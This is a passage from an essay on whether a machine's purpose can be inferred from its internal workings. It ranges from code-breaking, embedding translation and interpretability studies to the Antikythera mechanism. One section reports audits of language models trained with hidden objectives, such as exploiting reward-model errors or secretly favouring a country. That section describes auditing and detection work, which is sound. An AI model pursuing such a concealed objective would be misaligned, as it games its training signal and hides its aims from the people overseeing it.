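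Dennett also thinks that a device and its surroundings constrain each other. Someone could easily move the simple thermostat to a water tank without changing anything inside it. If someone moved the richer device, its sensors would register the difference and change its internal state to suit the new place. Its state is therefore a better clue to where it is, but an observer can use that clue only if she knows what the sensors respond to.

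### How long a coded message has to be

Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how much structure is enough to fix the interpretation of a certain kind of code. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender consistently replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The first letter has 26 possible replacements, the second has 25, and so on, so there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Picking out one key takes about 88 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

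English supplies this information because most strings of letters aren't English. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. In real English, each letter carries only about 1.5 bits on average, since we can often guess it from the letters before it. The difference of 3.2 bits is the *redundancy*, and each letter of the coded message supplies roughly that much evidence about the key. The message therefore needs about

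88 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

before we should expect only one key to turn it into sensible English. Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*. We can estimate the number of wrong keys that would still produce sensible English by multiplying the number of keys by 2 to the power of −3.2 for every letter:

| Letters in the message | Wrong keys that still give sensible English |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 90,000,000,000,000,000 |
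| 20 | about 22 million |
| 25 | about 330 |
| 28 | about 0.4 |
| 30 | about 0.005 |

The figures for very short messages exaggerate the ambiguity, since many of these keys differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. But Shannon reported that the estimate agreed with experience. A message of 30 letters nearly always has one solution, while it's usually easy to find several for a message of 20 letters.

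This is a precise case in which an uninterpreted pattern becomes practically unambiguous once there is enough of it. But the codebreaker has to know that the message is in English, what English is like, and that the sender used a simple substitution. If the original were a random string of letters, it would have no redundancy, and no length would be enough. Harman's three rules are more like a very short message, and we have no statistics on the kinds of machine people build that we could use to judge how unusual each reading would be.

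### Matching embeddings without a dictionary

Researchers have now done something similar with the embeddings of language models. An *embedding* is a list of several hundred numbers that a model produces for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same sentence can have completely different numbers in two models. Translating between two models' embeddings is usually done by feeding both models the same texts and comparing the results, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did it without any such pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

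The translator vec2vec was trained on a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, made from different texts. The training imposed several conditions. The translations had to be hard for a second network to distinguish from genuine embeddings. An embedding translated into the other model's code and back had to end up close to where it started. Embeddings that were close together had to stay close after translation. In one experiment, removing this last condition made the translations no better than chance.

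The researchers then tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new texts. When it translated from the model Granite to the model GTR, the result was closer to the correct embedding than to any other 99 per cent of the time. An alternative method got almost none right, even though the researchers gave it the full set of possible answers. Some pairs of models were much easier to translate between than others, and a few had such similar embeddings that the researchers could match the texts perfectly without translating.

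The method was less reliable on unfamiliar material such as medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent depending on the models. It also performed poorly with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, and in one case found none of the correct matches. It needed a lot of data. In one test, it found 81 per cent of the matches with 50,000 embeddings from the first model, but only 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later aligned embeddings without pairs using simpler, linear transformations.

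Jha and colleagues showed that such a translation can reveal the content of the hidden texts. They translated the embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, then used an existing method to turn the results back into rough text. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80 per cent of the emails, as judged by a language model. The translator had no access to the model that produced the embeddings, or to any email paired with its embedding.

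This counts against a strong version of the inference claim, that nobody could even guess what an unknown code was about from its internal relations. But the researchers had more than those relations to work with. They knew that the hidden documents were English texts. They could run the second model on any text, so they already knew what its embeddings stood for, and that model served as the labelled road map. During training, both sets of embeddings also came from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers.

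Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2024 for why the two codes should have the same shape. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models become more alike as they grow because they are all learning about the same reality. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of this for models that learn by treating two inputs as views of the same thing. If two such models learn from the same world, and their pairs of views are related in the same way, they end up with the same representation except for a rotation. The theorem assumes a common world rather than deriving one from the models' internals. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects Huh's explanation, arguing that what the models supposedly converge on, a probability distribution over events, isn't itself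 a representation.

A translator of this kind recovers what a text is about, but not what the embeddings are for. A company might store embeddings of its employees' emails to help them search their old messages, or to find out who was complaining about the management. The embeddings and their translation would be the same in both cases.

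## Controlled experiments on machines whose purpose was known

Most machines offer more clues to their purpose than a file of embeddings does. Experimenters can test how much these clues help by studying a machine they already understand as if they didn't know its purpose.

A success would show different things depending on what the investigators were looking for. Someone who finds the adding circuit in a pocket calculator has learned how it works, but not whether its owner is an accountant or a schoolchild. In most experiments of this kind, investigators try to find out how a machine does a job they can already name, so the experiments test Harman's inference claim only in part.

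### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed such a test as a thought experiment. His school mathematics teacher had advised testing a method on a problem with a known solution. He chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell. He imagined biologists trying to repair it with the methods they use on cells, knowing only that the box is "supposed to play music".

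The researchers first obtain many identical working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape, colour and size. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot at the radios with metal particles, and see what stops the music. A lucky researcher finds a wire that the radio needs in order to play. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory discovers that the radio needs a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and proves that the radio can play without the Most Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs.

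Lazebnik doesn't say what the objects are, but presumably they are two aerials for different wavebands. Anyone who knows that stations broadcast on more than one band can see why a radio would have both aerials and a switch to choose between them. The biologists know how removing either object or moving the switch affects the music, but they don't know why the radio has these parts. The story therefore illustrates Harman's claim about radios well.

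Lazebnik himself drew a different moral, about language. His biologists can replace a burnt component, because it looks different from the same component in a working radio. But if several parts are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections will reveal it, and he thinks the biologists would need a great deal of luck. An engineer could fix the radio because engineers draw circuits according to fixed rules, record the electrical value of each component, and recognise familiar groups of parts, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen before. (Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because he no longer had its circuit diagram.)

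An engineer recognises an amplifier from her experience of other amplifiers and what people use them for, much as a palaeontologist interprets a tooth by comparing it with other teeth. Even the biologists start with one fact about the radio's purpose, that it should play music. Without that fact, they would have no reason to call the silent radio broken.

### A processor running Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, took up Lazebnik's idea and experimented on a real computer chip, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the casing from several 6502s with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The group then wrote a simulator that gives the voltage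 on every wire and the state of every transistor.

Jonas and Kording had a complete record of the simulated chip's internal activity, at a rate of about 1.5 gigabytes per second. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were a behaviour of an animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls. The chip only started each game and drew the opening frames.

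Jonas and Kording also described in advance what a satisfactory understanding of the chip would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to the arithmetic unit and storing the sum, then fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description, which most computer science students learn.

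The best-known test in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" imitated studies of brain damage, in which scientists disable part of an animal's brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay switched on, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each of three video games.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
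|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed to start | 186 |
| Two games failed to start | 200 |
| All three games failed to start | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude from these results that 186 transistors were specialised for particular games, or that one of them was the Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, and a transistor that matters to only one of these three games may well matter to other games. Presumably Donkey Kong needed certain circuits during startup that the other two games didn't.

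No method could have found a transistor whose function was to run Donkey Kong, because the game is a program stored in memory outside the processor. The same processor could run payroll software equally well. What an adder contributes to a game therefore depends on a program outside the chip. This is a good example of Harman's point, but it is less clear how far it applies to brains, which don't load their behaviour from an external program.

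Jonas and Kording tried several other methods. Two involved the chip's *registers*, which each hold a single number, and its *accumulator*, which holds the results of arithmetic.

| Method | What it appeared to show | What Jonas and Kording knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is physically only one type, though some groups did share a role, such as storing a bit |
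| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five examples they displayed was directly related to it |
| Average the switching within each region | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another | The registers influenced the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator did not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
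| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Some of these results were correct, but Jonas and Kording could tell which ones only because they already understood the chip. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they interpreted the patterns by comparing them with 25 internal signals whose purpose they knew. Without knowing how the chip worked, an investigator could easily have dismissed the pattern that followed the clock and published a finding about the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness.

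Another of Jonas and Kording's tests had a similar problem. Pairs of transistors were so weakly correlated that they looked almost independent, but the assumption of independence failed badly for 64 transistors together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact, but in the chip it came from thousands of copies of one simple switch.

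Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists wouldn't understand a processor with their present approaches. They suggest that disabling transistors would be more informative if the experimenter could also control which instructions the chip was carrying out. They add that anyone who knew that processors have adders could have looked for one. The first suggestion involves changing what the chip receives from outside, and the second relies on knowledge of other processors. The record of the transistors was already complete, so neither suggestion involves making it more detailed.

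This result counts against the idea that enough internal data will by itself lead to understanding, but it is weaker evidence for the inference claim. Jonas and Kording used ordinary versions of methods that students learn, and they acknowledge that newer ones might do better. An electrical engineer with the same wiring diagram would probably have recognised the adders. Jonas and Kording also did not test whether the methods could reveal what people used the chip for, because they were trying to recover how it computes.

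Jonas and Kording also list many differences between the chip and a brain. Brains are noisy and slow, do far more things at once, and came about through evolution. Another difference is that a large mammal's brain has parts that are much more specialised than a processor's, so disabling one of them may be more informative than disabling a transistor in an adder that every program can use. Jonas and Kording accept that brains are more specialised, but they warn that the neat division of a brain into areas with separate jobs may be partly an illusion.

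Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues replied in the same year in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They considered it crucial that Jonas and Kording knew the answer beforehand, and they accepted that disabling the chip's parts had failed to explain how it worked. They proposed that experimenters study behaviour first, by breaking an animal's task down into its component processes, and only then look for the neurons that carry them out. They cited David Marr's comparison between explaining perception by neurons alone and explaining a bird's flight by feathers alone, and pointed out that bats fly without feathers and that birds can fly without flapping.

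This is close to Harman's view, because an animal's task usually involves things outside it. But the processor is an awkward example for Krakauer and colleagues. A close study of Donkey Kong would reveal a lot about the game but very little about how the chip decodes an instruction, since programmers could have written the same game for a different chip. To learn about this chip from its behaviour, an experimenter would have to run many programs and find what they had in common. Krakauer and colleagues do allow for such cases, noting that one circuit can produce several behaviours and that different circuits can produce the same one.

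### Edge detectors that measured curvature

The transistors that appeared to respond to brightness give reason for caution about Harman's own example from perception, the neurons that physiologists call edge detectors. Physiologists usually identify such a neuron by its *receptive field*, the pattern of light and dark in front of the eye that makes it fire. In 1988, Lehky and Sejnowski's *Network model of shape-from-shading* showed that a receptive field can suggest the wrong function.

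Lehky and Sejnowski used a learning algorithm to train a small artificial neural network on images of simple shaded surfaces. The network had to compute how strongly each surface curved, using only the gradual changes from light to dark. The units inside the trained network had receptive fields surprisingly like those of neurons in the visual cortex that scientists commonly thought detected edges or bars, and that nobody had previously connected with shading.

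A simplified unit makes this less mysterious. Suppose that it receives the brightness at three neighbouring points, doubles the middle value and subtracts the other two. The numbers in this table are invented, and the light comes from behind the viewer:

| What is in front of the unit | Left | Middle | Right | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evenly lit flat surface | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| A gently curved pillar | 20 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
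| A sharply curved pillar | 14 | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| A bright bar on a dark background | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A physiologist who tested the unit with bars, edges and blank screens would call it a bar detector, because the bar produces the largest response. But the unit's response also increases with curvature, because a pillar is brightest where it faces the light and darkens towards the sides, and a thinner pillar darkens faster. A later part of the network could use the unit to measure curvature even if the network never encountered a bar.

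The experiment supports Harman's claim that a unit's response to light isn't enough to establish its function, but it also shows that some of the missing information may be further inside the system. Lehky and Sejnowski recommend studying a neuron's *projective field*, its connections to the neurons that come after it. A physiologist who had recorded only the receptive field would have an incomplete description of the internal operation, so her mistake doesn't prove that a complete one would also have misled her.

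Those connections eventually lead to the network's output, a set of numbers. The numbers stand for curvature because Lehky and Sejnowski trained the network to make them match the surfaces' curvature. On the selected-effect account of function, this history could make measuring curvature the units' function, if training counts as a process similar to natural selection. On the causal-role account, the units' function depends on which ability we want to explain. A robot builder could connect the same units to a different output and use them to find painted lines.

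This shows that Harman was too quick to treat "edge detector" as the obvious wide description, since the wide description might need to mention curved surfaces as well. Whether neurons in a real visual cortex measure curvature remains open. They may instead detect edges, as physiologists thought, or contribute to both tasks.

The same caution applies to modern image networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a 2014 study by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. They reported that the early layers of one such network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. This finding tells us what the early layers respond to, but we also need to know what the later layers do with the result.

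### One unit, several apparent meanings

Researchers face a similar difficulty when they use sentences to interpret language models. They often interpret a unit by running a large collection of text through the model, picking out the sentences that activate the unit most strongly, and looking for a theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, published in 2021 by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, applied this method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

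Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the procedure with different collections of text. The top sentences from one collection, those that activated a unit most strongly, often shared a clear theme, which made the unit look like a detector for a single concept. But the top sentences from another collection could share a quite different theme. For example, a unit's top sentences might all be about battles in an encyclopaedia and all about bad weather in a set of novels. Someone who used only the encyclopaedia would confidently mislabel the unit as a detector for battles. The researchers found the same effect in combinations of units. They attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of English sentences that any ordinary collection of text covers.

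Choosing a collection of text is a little like choosing a normal context, but it differs because the model determines how the unit would respond to any given sentence. Someone who used both collections would find out about the battles and the weather, and could correct the label without learning anything about the model's purpose. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a mistake about internal operation that came from sampling too few inputs.

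A larger sample of sentences won't settle the harder question of whether the unit's response to bad weather is part of its function when a law firm uses the model only to read contracts.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls units that respond to several kinds of thing *polysemantic*. It reports that researchers have found such units in both artificial networks and brains, so an individual neuron is often the wrong part to interpret. Many researchers have since turned to *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature will have one meaning. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract such features from models with billions of parameters. But Sharkey and colleagues list problems with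 the method, including features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

### A network that adds in circles

The most complete success in this line of research came from a much smaller model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how the model had learned to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers start again at 0 after 112, as hours do on a 24-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113).

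A person would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network turned them into angles. It represented a number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 112. It then combined the values for a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

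Finally, it scored every possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

The network did this with several values of k and added up the scores. Addition modulo 5 is small enough to show why. Suppose we ask for 3 + 4, where the right answer is 2:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
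| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Either row alone would identify the right answer here, but the total separates it much more clearly from the wrong ones. With 113 numbers, a single value of k would give the best wrong answers a score of about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Different values of k give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out.

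Nanda and colleagues found the network's method by noticing regular waves in its internal values. They tested their explanation by removing parts of the network's activity. The network still answered correctly when they kept only the few frequencies in their explanation, and failed when they removed those frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method without being told what it was. Sharkey and colleagues say researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and cite it as evidence that a network can solve even a simple problem in an unexpected way. So a thorough study of a machine's inside can reveal how the machine works. But Nanda and colleagues had chosen the task and knew which number each input stood for. This made the sine and cosine waves in the network much easier to recognise, since they are a natural way to describe quantities that go round in a circle.

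To see how much this knowledge helped, suppose someone had replaced the 113 numbers with meaningless symbols. A mathematician could still run all 12,769 pairs through the network, and she would probably recognise the table of answers as addition on a circle. She could find the symbol for 0, because adding it changes nothing, but she couldn't tell which symbol stood for 1, because any of the other 112 would work if she renumbered the rest to match. In the example with 5 numbers, doubling each number turns 3 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 3 = 4, which is also correct.

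The mathematician would therefore discover the operation without any labels, which a strong version of the inference claim rules out. The ambiguity about 1 would hardly matter to her. But she wouldn't know that someone had built the network to help researchers study how networks learn, rather than to run a calendar or encode messages.

Her table also wouldn't show how the network got its answers. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition use a procedure they named the Pizza algorithm, rather than the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. Both give the same answers, so we can only tell them apart by examining the network's internals. Harman's thermostat presents the opposite problem, since its program is known but its task is unknown.

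### Searching for a hidden objective

Nanda and colleagues knew their network's task throughout. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a better-controlled test in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model an unusual objective and asked other people, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model.

The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring answers. Reward models can mistakenly give high scores to bad answers. Marks and colleagues first trained their language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also began to exploit errors that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores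 from reward models and not just a list of tricks.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model's behaviour, and for its cause:

| Teams | Access to the model's internals | Access to its training data | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | yes | yes | all three |
| One team | no | no | no |

The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw revealing responses from the model, and searches of the training data. This experiment is stronger evidence against the inference claim than the others, because the investigators didn't know the answer and most of them found it.

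But they didn't find it from internal operation alone. They also had the training data, which is a record of the model's past and included documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit. The fourth team had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered more. A fifth team with the internals but no training data would have tested Harman's claim better.

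It also helped that the teams knew they were looking for something worrying, could talk to the model in English, and were familiar with how developers train such models. Someone who had never heard of a reward model would have found it hard to describe the objective even after finding the relevant features. The model's makers had built it to find out how well people could investigate such models, so the objective wasn't its purpose, at least from their point of view.

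Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods reliably. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secretly favouring a particular country, and used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but a tool that worked well by itself didn't necessarily improve the agent's investigation. The hidden behaviour was also easier to expose when researchers had implanted it by training the model on documents rather than on examples of the behaviour itself.

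### The present state of mechanistic interpretability

Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that the more complex neural networks were still completely opaque. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since made them less opaque, but Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. In their survey, they ask whether understanding a model's internals makes it safer. They think it is not yet clear that current methods can deal with the most serious failures, and they warn that a partial or mistaken explanation could create false confidence.

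Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. The second step includes finding what activates a part and what effects it has later, which correspond to Lehky and Sejnowski's receptive and projective fields. For the third step, some researchers use models with a known mechanism or a deliberately implanted behaviour, so checking an analysis against a known answer is now a standard part of the field.

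Other researchers instead start with a concept that a model might use, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and look for the parts that correspond to it. They can do this only if they already know the concept. Similarly, Jonas and Kording could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors have them. Reverse engineering is supposed to find concepts that nobody thought of, but someone still has to recognise them. Researchers could recognise the modular-addition network's strategy because mathematicians already had a name for it.

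The field's idea of understanding also differs from Harman's. Sharkey and colleagues say a person understands how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical aim, such as controlling it. By this standard, someone who could predict the outputs of Harman's thermostat would understand it, although anyone who wanted to improve it would still need to know what counted as an improvement.

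An example from Sharkey and colleagues shows why researchers look beyond the network itself. Some image models identify a fish partly by the fingers around it, because anglers often hold up their catch in photographs. A researcher might find a unit that responds to fingers, follow its connections and discover that it makes the model more likely to answer "fish". She could describe this mechanism perfectly and still not understand why fingers would indicate a fish until she looked at the photographs.

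Many researchers now study how training shapes a model. Barez and colleagues distinguish six approaches to interpretability, including one that studies how a model's mechanisms develop during training and another that looks for the causes of its behaviour over time. They also describe methods for tracing a model's output back to particular training texts. They observe that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. The training data can therefore contain an explanation of the model's behaviour that its developers did not deliberately put there.

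## Artefacts and programs whose purpose had to be discovered

Someone who can't explain a trained network can look at its training data or ask its developers. Investigators had no such help with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears that divers recovered from a Roman shipwreck in 1901. Tony Freeth writes in *Decoding an Ancient Computer* (Scientific American, 2009) that historians know of nothing as sophisticated from the following thousand years. Investigators therefore had no similar machines to compare it with, whereas Lazebnik's engineer could compare an unfamiliar radio with others she had seen.

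### Counting teeth through the corrosion

The first good clues were numbers written on the device. The German philologist Albert Rehm found 19, 76 and 223 on one fragment in 1905 and 1906, according to Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets*. Rehm could make sense of them because he knew some ancient astronomy. Nineteen years are almost exactly 235 lunar months, so after 19 years the Moon shows the same phase on the same date. This is the *Metonic cycle*, and 76 years is a Greek refinement of it. An eclipse is usually followed by a very similar one 223 lunar months later, a period called the *Saros*.

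The gears were harder to study, because most were incomplete and corrosion had stuck them together. In *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006) used X-ray tomography, which combines X-rays taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image. This let them view each layer separately and read letters buried inside the fragments. Where teeth were missing, they measured the angles between the surviving tips and calculated which number of evenly spaced teeth fitted best. This takes precision, since adjacent tips on a 127-tooth gear are only about 0.02 degrees further apart than those on a 128-tooth gear.

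Several of the numbers they obtained matched astronomical facts that were already known:

| Number | Where it occurs on the device | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 235 | an inscription, and the divisions of the upper back dial | lunar months in 19 years |
| 223 | an inscription, the divisions of the lower back dial, and the teeth of a large gear | lunar months from one eclipse to a similar one |
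| 127 | the teeth of one gear | half of 254, the number of times the Moon circles the zodiac in 19 years |
| 53 | the teeth of two gears | a factor in the rate at which the Moon's orbit turns |

The gear with 127 teeth belongs to a train that starts from a 64-tooth gear turning once a year. That gear drives one with 38 teeth. On the same shaft as the 38-tooth gear is one with 48 teeth, which drives one with 24, and on the next shaft is the 127-tooth gear, which drives one with 32. A small gear turns faster than a large one that drives it, in proportion to their teeth, so each year the last gear makes

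64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 turns.

It therefore turns 254 times in 19 years, which is how many times the Moon goes round the zodiac. The Sun appears to go round 19 times in the same period. In a lunar month, the time from one full moon to the next, the Moon gains one lap on the Sun, so 19 years contain 254 − 19 = 235 lunar months.

It's hard to think of a reason for choosing 127 teeth other than to produce the ratio 254/19 exactly, which requires at least one gear with 127 teeth or a multiple of 127. Because 127 is prime, such a gear is awkward to mark out, and a maker who only wanted a pointer to turn about thirteen times a year could have used easier numbers.

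The number 53 is even more distinctive. The Moon's distance from the Earth varies, and its farthest point, the apogee, slowly moves round the sky. The Moon returns to its apogee 239 times in 223 lunar months, so in 19 years, which contain 235 lunar months, it returns 235 × 239/223, or about 251.86, times. The Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times in those years, so the apogee must go round about 2.14 times, or once in roughly nine years. The exact number of turns is 477/223, and 477 is 9 × 53. Michael Wright, a curator at London's Science Museum, had estimated that one of the gears had 53 teeth before Freeth realised why it would need them, so Wright couldn't have adjusted his count to suit Freeth's theory.

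Some other numbers depended more on the theory. Freeth estimated from the surviving part of the lower back dial that the whole dial had between 220 and 225 divisions, and he considered 223 the obvious candidate because he knew about the Saros. If that had been the only evidence, he might have settled on 223 just because he expected it. But 223 is also inscribed on the device, and the dial carries marks for eclipses of the Sun and Moon. Freeth and colleagues compared the 16 identifiable marks with records and calculations of ancient eclipses, and found 121 possible starting dates between 400 and 1 BC that matched every mark.

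They made at least one mistake. In 2006 they read a small dial on the back, divided into quarters, as a counter for the 76-year cycle, which consists of four 19-year cycles. Freeth later found the word "NEMEA", which refers to the Nemean Games, beside one quarter. The team then found the names of other athletic festivals around the dial, including the Olympics. The dial shows which games are due in each year of a four-year cycle. A dial divided into four could have many purposes, and the team found the right one only because the dial was labelled.

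### Dennett's good orrery

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, uses the Antikythera mechanism as an example of how we work out what an object is for. He says it was almost certainly an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, and that "the proof of that is that it would be a good orrery". He thinks we should generally look for a job that the object would do well. If an object would have made a poor cherry-pitter, that is evidence that it wasn't one.

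Another of his examples is the *cerce*, a device that medieval builders used in some way to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Eugène Viollet-le-Duc thought it was movable staging. John Fitchen argued that it would have been too weak for this when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template. Fitchen could judge the cerce's strength from its structure, but he had to look at the cathedrals to know that the vaults lacked these irregularities.

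Applying Dennett's rule to the Antikythera mechanism also requires outside knowledge, because nobody can judge whether a device is a good orrery without knowing how the planets move. He also exaggerates what investigators learned from the wheels. He says that the wheels' periods of rotation led to an accurate representation of the planets' motions, but the wheels that investigators understood in 1990 concerned the Sun and Moon. His account omits the inscriptions, which had pointed Rehm in the right direction.

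The dial with four quarters is a direct problem for Dennett's rule, since it would have made a good counter for the 76-year cycle. Dennett could answer that the labels are part of the design, and that naming the games on the dial makes it better suited to tracking them than to tracking the 76-year cycle. That is reasonable, but identifying the dial's purpose then depends largely on being able to read Greek.

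Dennett also concludes, more radically, that there need not be one right answer to what something is for. He treats an inventor as just another user, so a mainframe computer that someone now uses to anchor a boat is an anchor, whatever its makers wanted. On this view, if a wealthy Roman bought the Antikythera mechanism to impress his guests, its Greek maker's intentions would not override his. The gears would turn the same way for either purpose, and they don't show whether the original owner wanted to teach astronomy, fix the dates of festivals or look for omens in eclipses.

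### What researchers still dispute

The front of the mechanism is less well understood than the back because more of it is missing. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) proposes a display with a ring for each of the five planets known to the Greeks. An inscription on the back cover describes such a display, and the front cover gives the number 462 in its section on Venus. In 462 years, Venus goes through its cycle of positions relative to the Sun almost exactly 289 times. But the gearing for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn is entirely lost, and Freeth and colleagues don't claim their model is a replica.

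*A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (2021) assigns to Venus a loose 63-tooth gear whose place in the machine was disputed. Part of the argument is that 63 and 462, the number of years in the mechanism's Venus cycle, are both divisible by 3 and 7. This is much weaker evidence than the 53-tooth gears provided, because many numbers are divisible by 3 and 7. The assignment is also supported by a disc attached to the gear, which is the right size to carry a pin for Venus. *The Draconic gearing of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2021) instead puts the gear in a train that follows the Moon's crossings of the plane of the Earth's orbit, which determine when eclipses can happen. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) raises the question of whether the device was a planetarium or a calculator of solar and lunar time.

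The calendar ring on the front is also in dispute. It has a row of holes underneath, and only part of it survives. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues calculated that the complete ring had 365 holes, one for each day of the Egyptian year. Ancient Origins' *30 Surviving Gears Show the Antikythera Mechanism Was an Ancient Analog Computer* reports that Graham Woan and Joseph Bayley concluded in 2024 that the number was most likely 354 or 355. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so their figure suggests a lunar calendar, but the ring carries the names of the Egyptian months, which fit a 365-day year.

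According to Ancient Origins, a 2025 preprint by Szigety and Arenas found that the device would jam if its gears were as irregular as researchers' measurements suggest. A device that jammed would be a poor orrery, so Dennett's rule, applied strictly, would count against the astronomical reading. Corrosion has probably exaggerated the irregularities. Preferring that explanation means assuming that the device once worked, which is the kind of assumption Dennett says every interpreter has to make.

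### Roman dodecahedra

People have found more than a hundred Roman dodecahedra since 1739, but archaeologists know little about them. Each is a hollow copper-alloy object with twelve five-sided faces and a knob at every corner. Each face has a round hole in the middle, and the holes differ in size. The objects date from the second to the fourth century AD and come mostly from the north-western provinces of the empire. No known Roman text mentions them.

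The purpose of a Roman dodecahedron is uncertain, even though anyone can measure it inside and out. It has no moving parts that would limit how someone could use it, no letters or numbers, and very few signs of wear. People have suggested that it was a candle holder, a surveying instrument, a gauge, a tool for knitting gloves or a religious object.

Most of these uses are possible but leave some features unexplained. Holes of different sizes could hold candles of different thicknesses, but a candle holder doesn't need twelve of them. Someone could knit a glove around the knobs, but that wouldn't explain why the holes differ in size, and archaeologists have found no Roman knitting. A surveyor could judge distance by looking through two opposite holes at an object of known height, but would have to remember which pair to use because the holes are unmarked. A religious purpose could account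 for every feature, but it predicts none of them because a religious object might have any shape its makers thought appropriate.

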